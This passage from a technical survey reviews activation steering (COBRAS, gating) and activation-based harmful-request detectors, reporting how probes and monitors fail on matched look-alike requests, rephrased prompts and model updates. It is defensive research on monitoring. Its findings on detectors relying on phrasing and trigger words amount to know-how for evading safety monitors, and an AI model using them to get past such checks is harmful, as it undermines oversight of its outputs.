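The main experiments used four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and three tasks. On TruthfulQA, judge models decided whether each answer was truthful and informative. On UltraFeedback, a collection of general requests, a reward model compared steered and unsteered answers, so 50% means no improvement. On RealToxicityPrompts, an automated service rated the toxicity of the model's continuations on a scale from 0 to 1. The averages over three runs were:

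| Model | TruthfulQA, unsteered | Best earlier method | COBRAS | UltraFeedback win rate | Toxicity, unsteered | Toxicity, COBRAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 29.1% | 40.0% | 40.3% | 52.8% | 0.255 | 0.138 |
| Mistral-7B | 36.9% | 65.2% | 66.4% | 57.1% | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| LLaMA3.1-8B | 43.0% | 63.5% | 68.1% | 59.7% | 0.218 | 0.107 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.8% | 69.2% | 69.7% | 51.9% | 0.194 | 0.114 |

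COBRAS improved on the unsteered model in every case, but on TruthfulQA it led the best earlier method by about a point or less on three of the four models, which is within the variation between runs. Dalili and colleagues measured 32.1% for ODESteer on Falcon-7B, ten points below the figure from Zhao and colleagues, and that higher figure would have beaten COBRAS. CAA had a better toxicity score than COBRAS on Falcon-7B, at 0.076, but its text was much less fluent.

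The gate was off in all of these runs, and without it the same steering can badly damage other abilities. On LLaMA3.1-8B, steering fitted to TruthfulQA reduced accuracy on GSM8K from 48.7% to 1.3% and on MMLU from 61.6% to 48.5%. With the support gate at c = 0.8, accuracy returned to 48.6% on GSM8K and 61.6% on MMLU, while the TruthfulQA score fell from 68.1% to 64.8%.

Dalili and colleagues also built a simpler gate that works with any steering method. It uses the angle D from the prompt to its 32nd-nearest undesired example:

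g = 1 / [1 + (D / D_ref)²⁰⁰]

D_ref is the 98th percentile of the same distance among the undesired examples. On LLaMA3.1-8B, the nearest-neighbour gate cost each method 1.8 to 4.5 percentage points on TruthfulQA and restored most or all of its accuracy on GSM8K:

| Method | TruthfulQA, no gate | TruthfulQA, gate | GSM8K, no gate | GSM8K, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAA | 61.0% | 58.6% | 15.8% | 48.9% |
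| ODESteer | 62.5% | 58.2% | 20.4% | 49.5% |
| SphericalSteer | 63.5% | 61.7% | 1.0% | 47.3% |
| COBRAS | 68.1% | 63.6% | 1.3% | 47.7% |

This gate is very sensitive to its calibration. With an exponent of 200, a distance 1% above D_ref leaves 12% of the steering strength, while a distance 1% below leaves 88%. Moving D_ref from the 98th to the 99.5th percentile reduced COBRAS's accuracy on GSM8K from 47.5% to 11.6%. The likely cause is that the examples used to set D_ref ended with an answer, but the gate scores prompts that don't have one yet. Even a typical TruthfulQA prompt was at the 96th percentile, and a typical GSM8K prompt was at the 99.2nd. A detector's abstention rule could fail in the same way.

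### Which parts of COBRAS matter

The kernel weights seem to contribute little to steering. For each sample, COBRAS sets the bandwidth to the angle between the current activation and the farthest example in that sample. Kernel values therefore lie between 0.61 and 1, so every example counts almost equally before the transport weights apply. When Dalili and colleagues replaced all the weights with equal ones on LLaMA3.1-8B, the TruthfulQA score fell only from 63.6% to 62.9%, which could easily be noise. With equal weights, the steering direction is close to a difference in means. In a separate test, using only the 64 nearest examples from each sample lowered the score from 67.5% to 61.6%. These results count somewhat against the idea that local density estimates capture something linear methods miss.

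A linear score, by contrast, had a large effect on the same model. COBRAS multiplies the steering strength by

1 / [1 + exp(40·cos(x, μ))]

where μ is the direction of the difference between the sample means. This reduces the push on activations that already point towards the desired behaviour. Without this factor, the TruthfulQA score fell from 63.6% to 34.3%, mostly because answers became uninformative. Part of this drop came from stronger steering overall, but the score was still only 50.4% after Dalili and colleagues shortened the steps to compensate. The benefit doesn't hold for every model, since Qwen2.5-7B did better with a constant factor of one half.

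Replacing angles with straight-line distances lowered the TruthfulQA score to 61.5% and GSM8K accuracy from 49.5% to 15.1%, but didn't change MMLU accuracy. The gate no longer weakened steering enough on the mathematics prompts. Two unit-length activations at angle θ are 2·sin(θ/2) apart, so straight-line distance ranks neighbours in the same order as the angle. The large drop therefore suggests that the straight-line version also used the activations' original lengths, but the paper doesn't specify this. If so, the result is evidence that length normalisation can help a familiarity score, at least for this model and these prompts.

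### Computational cost

With 1,311 desired and 1,672 undesired examples, COBRAS increased the time per decoding step on LLaMA3.1-8B by 32%, from 62.5 to 82.7 milliseconds. Using a quarter of the examples and two steps instead of ten reduced the overhead to 7% but lowered the TruthfulQA score by 1.8 points. The transport problem also requires a distance for every pair of desired and undesired examples, which takes 37 GiB of memory with 100,000 examples of each kind.

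A detector based on the plain kernel ratio would avoid most of this computation. It needs only the angle between each new activation and every recorded one, with no transport weights or repeated steps. With 2,983 recorded activations of 4,096 coordinates each, this takes about 12 million multiplications per new activation, while the model uses roughly 8 billion to process one token.

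## Tests on look-alike and unfamiliar inputs

A score learned from two samples can respond to any difference between them. Held-out texts from the same sources contain the same differences, so testing on them doesn't reveal which ones the score relies on. Testers can investigate this with look-alike inputs, such as harmless requests that share the topic and wording of harmful ones, and with inputs from sources absent from the training data (distribution shift).

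Most detectors in the published tests are linear probes or compare distances to recorded examples. None uses a kernel density ratio, but one would also start from two samples, so many of the same problems apply.

### Harmful and harmless requests on the same topic

*The Entanglement Wall* starts with a simple score, the projection of an activation onto the difference between the average activations for AdvBench's harmful prompts and Alpaca's ordinary instructions. The threshold is the 5th percentile of the scores of separate AdvBench prompts, so the detector should catch about 95% of them. On held-out prompts from the same two sources, the AUROC was 0.996 to 0.999.

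The paper then applied the same score and threshold to 70 pairs of requests. Both requests in a pair concern the same topic, and each is 20 to 38 words long. One asks for something that would materially help someone cause harm, and the other asks for legitimate work such as analysis, moderation or prevention. A language model drafted the pairs, and every pair was manually reviewed.

On these pairs the AUROC fell to between 0.701 and 0.860, depending on the model. The threshold blocked 68.6% to 98.6% of the harmless requests. (These figures come from the revised version of the paper. The first version used different pairs and found AUROCs of 0.590 to 0.690 on its full set of 163.)

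The score still contained some information about harm, since it ranked the harmful request above its harmless counterpart in 83% to 93% of pairs. But scores varied so much between pairs that no single threshold worked well for all of them. If scores were normally distributed, an AUROC of 0.70 and 83% correctly ordered pairs would mean that the two requests in a pair share about 70% of the variance in scores. Topic probably accounts for much of this shared variance.

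The threshold also failed because both kinds of request scored higher than the source data suggested. On another 43 pairs, the threshold flagged every request, harmful or harmless, in three of the five models. A shift like this leaves the AUROC unchanged if it affects all inputs equally, but it makes the old threshold useless.

The same threshold blocked at most 1.2% of XSTest's safe prompts, which only sound dangerous. Testing only on XSTest would have suggested that the detector handles look-alikes very well. As with LatentBiopsy, the low rate may be because XSTest's prompts are questions, while AdvBench's are commands.

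### More flexible classifiers

*The Entanglement Wall* also trained three other classifiers on the AdvBench and Alpaca activations. One is a support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel, whose score is a weighted sum of bumps centred on training activations. It is the closest of the three to a kernel density ratio. Two further classifiers used only the text, through the frequencies of words or of short character sequences. Each kept the threshold from its source data:

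| Classifier | AUROC, source data | AUROC, matched pairs | Harmful requests detected | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.999–1.000 | 0.799–0.893 | 43–67% | 1–7% |
| Gaussian-kernel SVM | 0.998–1.000 | 0.726–0.803 | 20–57% | 1–21% |
| Small neural network | 0.999–1.000 | 0.778–0.876 | 29–53% | 0–6% |
| Word frequencies | 0.976 | 0.535 | 73% | 66% |
| Character sequences | 0.987 | 0.567 | 79% | 80% |

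The trained classifiers blocked far fewer harmless requests than the difference-in-means method did, but in most models they missed about half or more of the harmful ones. Logistic regression ranked the pairs better than the kernel method in all five models, so these results don't suggest that a more flexible boundary transfers better.

This is only weak evidence against kernel density ratios, because the SVM used a wide kernel. For standardised activations with 4,096 coordinates, its settings correspond to a bandwidth of about 45, which is half the typical distance between two points. A narrower kernel might have behaved differently, though the earlier calculations suggest that using one would mostly have amounted to comparing nearest neighbours.

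A high AUROC on the source data proves little. A text classifier using only word frequencies separated AdvBench from Alpaca almost perfectly but did barely better than chance on the matched pairs.

### A monitor that compares nearest examples

The first version of *The Entanglement Wall* also tested a monitor that uses activations from the model's answer. The monitor stores five typical activations, scaled to unit length, for each of 24 dangerous and 19 harmless categories. For each generated token, it subtracts the highest similarity to any harmless activation from the highest similarity to any dangerous one. It averages this difference from the start of the answer to the first sentence boundary or the 20th token, and blocks the answer if the average is positive.

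For a single token, this gives the same classification as a kernel density ratio on length-normalised activations with a very narrow shared bandwidth and a threshold of zero. Its errors are therefore particularly relevant to kernel detectors.

The monitor blocked 95.5% to 97.7% of the attacks that got the model to comply, as classified by a judge model, but also 59.6% to 68.4% of the safe XSTest prompts. In the revised version, a monitor of the same design detected 90% to 99% of the harmful requests in the 70 new pairs and blocked 46% to 74% of the harmless ones.

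The threshold caused part of the problem. The monitor's AUROC on the new pairs was 0.88 to 0.95, much higher than that of the difference in means. With Qwen2.5-7B, it missed 3% of harmful requests and blocked 74% of harmless ones, an average error of 39%. Choosing the threshold on some of the pairs reduced the average error on the rest to about 9%. An operator can make the same correction with a small set of look-alike inputs, as long as the final test uses different ones.

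A threshold of zero also biases this monitor toward blocking, because there are more dangerous categories than harmless ones and an activation therefore has more chances to lie close to a dangerous example. The first version of the paper used equal numbers of each, and the blocking rates were only modestly lower, so the imbalance explains a small part of the errors.

### Sentence form and trigger words

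In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) investigated which features such detectors use. They trained support vector machines on last-token activations from seven models, with Alpaca as the benign set and either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions as the malicious set. The classifiers were at least 98.8% accurate on held-out prompts from the same sets, but they detected only 0% to 30.5% of the malicious prompts in HarmBench and 0.4% to 43.4% of those in AdvBench.

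Sentence form could explain much of this loss. The two malicious training sets consist mostly of questions, while Alpaca consists mostly of instructions. A classifier that learned this difference would classify AdvBench's commands as benign because they look like Alpaca's instructions.

Wang and colleagues tested more directly how much classifiers rely on form. They asked GPT-4o to replace the harmful content of malicious prompts while keeping the grammar and length, so "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Classifiers trained on the original prompts labelled only 8% to 37% of the cleaned prompts as benign, although nearly all presumably were. After GPT-4o rephrased the cleaned AdvBench and HarmBench prompts, the classifiers labelled 83% to 100% of them as benign. The rephrasing was supposed to preserve meaning, so the classifiers must have relied heavily on phrasing.

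The activation classifiers also relied on trigger words, since they flagged 40% to 80% of safe XSTest prompts, such as one about killing a Python process. A naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short phrases, was nearly as accurate on the original datasets, with an accuracy of 84% to 100%, usually above 95%.

Wang and colleagues conclude that probes learn surface patterns instead of harmfulness. The evidence for surface patterns is strong, but it doesn't show that activations lack information about harm. None of the benign training texts combined the form of a malicious prompt with harmless content, so the classifiers could fit the training data without separating form from content.

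The cleaned prompts were also strange. GPT-4o was instructed to choose replacements that sounded or looked like the original words, and was given "lauder clothes" as an example substitute for "launder money". Some of the errors may therefore be due to the odd wording. When asked directly, the models themselves classified the original prompts with 96.5% to 100% accuracy, but this test didn't include the cleaned prompts, so it doesn't show whether the models would have done better on those.

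### Why another study found much better results

*Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) reports much better results for linear scores. The main tests covered 12 small models, with a base, an instruction-tuned and an abliterated version from each of four families. The best method used 100 AdvBench and 100 Alpaca prompts to find the direction that maximises a smooth approximation of the AUROC. On the test prompts, its mean AUROC was 0.982, and it caught 79.7% of harmful prompts at a 1% false-positive rate. Using the difference in means as the direction gave 0.975 and 70.6%.

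The direction also worked on harmful prompts from other sources. Averaged over the 12 models, the AUROCs were:

| Harmful prompts | Against Alpaca | Against safe XSTest prompts |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 0.992 | 0.998 |
| HarmBench | 0.961 | 0.979 |
| JailbreakBench | 0.962 | 0.975 |

Differences in the tests could explain most of the apparent contradiction between these results and the other two studies. *The Entanglement Wall* fitted nearly the same kind of direction on the same two sources and also found a near-perfect AUROC there. Its scores fell only when harmful and harmless requests shared a topic, and Llorente-Saguer's tests included no such pairs. XSTest prompts share some words with harmful ones, but they aren't matched to individual prompts in HarmBench or JailbreakBench.

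The training data differed too. Llorente-Saguer trained on AdvBench's commands, and the other harmful sets in the test contained similar direct requests. Wang and colleagues trained mostly on malicious questions and tested on commands. Both call this testing on new data, but the form of the requests probably changed much more in Wang's study.

The studies also set their thresholds differently. Llorente-Saguer measured the detection rate at a threshold chosen to give 1% false positives on the test prompts. Wang and colleagues kept the boundary from training, as an operator would have to do with unlabelled traffic. They report accuracy, not AUROC, so their classifiers may have ranked new prompts better than the accuracy figures suggest.

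The disagreement could have other causes, including the choice of models, layers and tokens. Wang and colleagues did try early, middle and late layers, and all failed badly on AdvBench.

Llorente-Saguer removed final punctuation from the prompts before recording any activations. AdvBench prompts all end in a full stop and Alpaca prompts usually don't, so punctuation alone separated the two sets with an AUROC above 0.99. Less obvious differences between the sets could remain.

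Distribution shift can also come from a change to the model. When Llorente-Saguer applied the difference in means from the base version of Gemma-3 to its instruction-tuned version, detection at a 1% false-positive rate was 17.5%, compared with 75.1% for a direction fitted to the tuned version. Detection fell much less in the other three model families. The operator can't know in advance how far further training will move the activations, so recording both samples again after every model update is safest.

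### A small example of good ranking and poor precision

Xu, in *The Geometry of Jailbreaks*, gives another example of a high AUROC with many false alarms. This small Dartmouth study used a one-billion-parameter Llama model and harmful prompts with suffixes designed to make it comply. The detector averages the activations over the first eight tokens of the reply and computes

score = mean distance to the 5 nearest refusals − mean distance to the 5 nearest harmful answers

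On 226 refusals and 14 harmful answers, the AUROC was 0.960, but the area under the precision–recall curve was only 0.587. This second measure summarises the share of alarms that are correct across different detection rates, and guessing would score about 0.06. The reported accuracy and F1 score imply that the detector caught 13 of the 14 harmful answers and raised 27 false alarms, so about 33% of its alarms were correct. With equal numbers of refusals and harmful answers, the same error rates would make about 89% of alarms correct.

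The fitting data also contained 526 refusals but only 33 harmful answers. On average, new harmful answers were slightly farther from their nearest recorded harmful answers (2.98) than from their nearest refusals (2.91). A threshold of zero would therefore have worked poorly, even though the detector ranked the replies well.

Xu compared refusals of harmful requests with harmful answers to them. The two usually start with different words, so the detector may have recognised only the wording of a refusal. Xu did not compare harmful requests with harmless ones, so the test doesn't show whether the detector could recognise a harmless request on a dangerous topic.

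### What a better density estimate cannot repair

An exact density ratio can make the same mistakes as these probes. Suppose that an activation shows only two things, the form of a text and a sign of harmful content, and that the two are independent within each sample. The exact risk score is then

risk score = log ratio for form + log ratio for content

Suppose 95% of restricted texts and 5% of sanitised texts are commands, and the rest are questions. A text's form then adds ln 19 ≈ 2.9 nats to the log density ratio of restricted to sanitised text if it is a command, and subtracts the same amount if it is a question. Suppose also that the sign of harmful content appears in 90% of restricted texts and 10% of sanitised texts. Its presence then adds ln 9 ≈ 2.2 nats, and its absence subtracts the same amount.

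A harmless command without the sign scores 2.9 − 2.2 = 0.7, and a harmful question with it scores −0.7, so at a threshold of zero the verdict depends entirely on form. The detector is right 95% of the time on new texts from the same sources, but only 50% of the time in deployment if form is unrelated to harm there. A detector that used only the content would be right 90% of the time in both cases.

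These scores come from exact densities, so a better bandwidth, a better projection or more data from the same sources would not improve them. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, the density ratio is the best test for telling these two samples apart, and form is valid evidence for that task. If both samples had the same share of commands, form would contribute nothing, and the ratio would become the detector that uses only content.

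Density ratios may avoid some failures of the simple probes. A single direction can't represent every combination of words and context. A density ratio could in principle learn that "kill" is harmless near "process" and harmful near a person's name. The difference in means is also a poor estimate of the ratio because it ignores how much activations vary in each direction. Logistic regression ranked the matched pairs better using the same source data, so the choice of estimator matters.

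The training samples seem to matter more. *The Entanglement Wall* trained Gaussian-kernel SVMs on some of the matched pairs and tested them on the rest, obtaining AUROCs of 0.980 to 0.991 on three models. SVMs trained on AdvBench and Alpaca had reached only 0.726 to 0.783 on the same models. The activations therefore contained enough information to separate the pairs. However, the training and test pairs were constructed the same way, so part of the improvement may come from quirks of that construction.

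The revised paper also fitted two scores to a broader collection of about 3,000 requests in 43 categories. The first applies Fisher's formula after reducing the activations to at most 150 dimensions. The second estimates the covariance separately for each input, from the 125 nearest examples in each class, so it is closer to a local density estimate. On the 70 matched pairs, with thresholds from the broader collection, the results were:

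| Score | AUROC | Harmful requests detected | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher's formula, one covariance | 0.945–0.974 | 94–97% | 16–26% |
| Covariance from nearby examples | 0.943–0.964 | 87–94% | 13–16% |

Both scores are much better than anything trained on AdvBench and Alpaca. But the data, the pooling and the prompt format changed along with the estimator, so the comparison doesn't show which change helped. The paper also chose these two scores for this test after seeing how well they ranked the pairs, so the results may overstate their performance.

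The local estimate did not clearly improve on the global one. On 217 other pairs, it detected 56% to 70% of harmful requests, compared with 81% to 85% for Fisher's formula, while both blocked 5% to 7% of harmless ones. The scores had blocked 0.2% of harmless requests in the data used to set the threshold, so even the better samples underestimated how often harmless look-alikes would be blocked.

### What sanitised pairs must hold constant

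Ideally, the two texts in a pair differ only in the restricted content and in whatever must change with it. Everything else that leaves a trace in the activations should have the same distribution in both samples:

- **Topic and vocabulary.** Both samples need the same subjects and the same alarming words. Otherwise the ratio will treat a subject or a word as evidence of harm.
- **Form.** This includes length, punctuation, tone, language, the chat template and whether the text is a question or a command. The final word matters too if the detector uses the last token.
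- **Origin.** If a language model writes or edits only the sanitised texts, the ratio can learn to recognise its style. The operator can reduce this problem by having the same model rephrase the restricted texts without changing their content.
- **The model's reaction.** If the detector uses activations from the answer, and the model refuses only the restricted requests, the ratio may measure refusal. It could then miss the cases in which the model complies.

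This is hard to achieve even in a study designed for it. In *The Entanglement Wall*, an automated judge that agreed with 94% of the manual labels found that 93% of pairs shared a topic, but only 72% had the same kind of request. Asking for prevention advice instead of instructions almost inevitably changes the wording, and some of that change is part of the distinction the operator wants. If a text classifier can separate the pairs, that is therefore a warning sign, but it doesn't prove that the pairs are bad.

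Leaving a whole batch of generated pairs out of training is a more useful check. In the first version of *The Entanglement Wall*, classifiers trained on matched pairs had AUROCs of 0.888 to 0.929 on new pairs from the same batches, but 0.661 to 0.780 on pairs from batches left out of training. Text classifiers based on word and character frequencies fell from about 0.85 to between 0.557 and 0.603. Both kinds of classifier had probably learned traces of how each batch was made.

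The pair-trained classifiers in that version also blocked 80% to 100% of safe XSTest prompts when the threshold was set for 95% detection on the pairs. Matching removes unwanted differences within the pairs, but it doesn't train the detector on harmless inputs outside them. An operator therefore needs at least two tests, one with matched pairs from new batches or authors and one with ordinary permitted traffic. Inputs chosen to defeat the detector are harder to classify than those in either test.

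The operator should also check that the labels correspond to a difference in consequences. For this check in the first version of the paper, three models answered both requests in 70 of the pairs. A judge found materially harmful help in 26% to 61% of answers to the harmful requests and in at most 1.4% of answers to the harmless ones. If the two rates had been similar, the pairs would have been useless as a test of risk.
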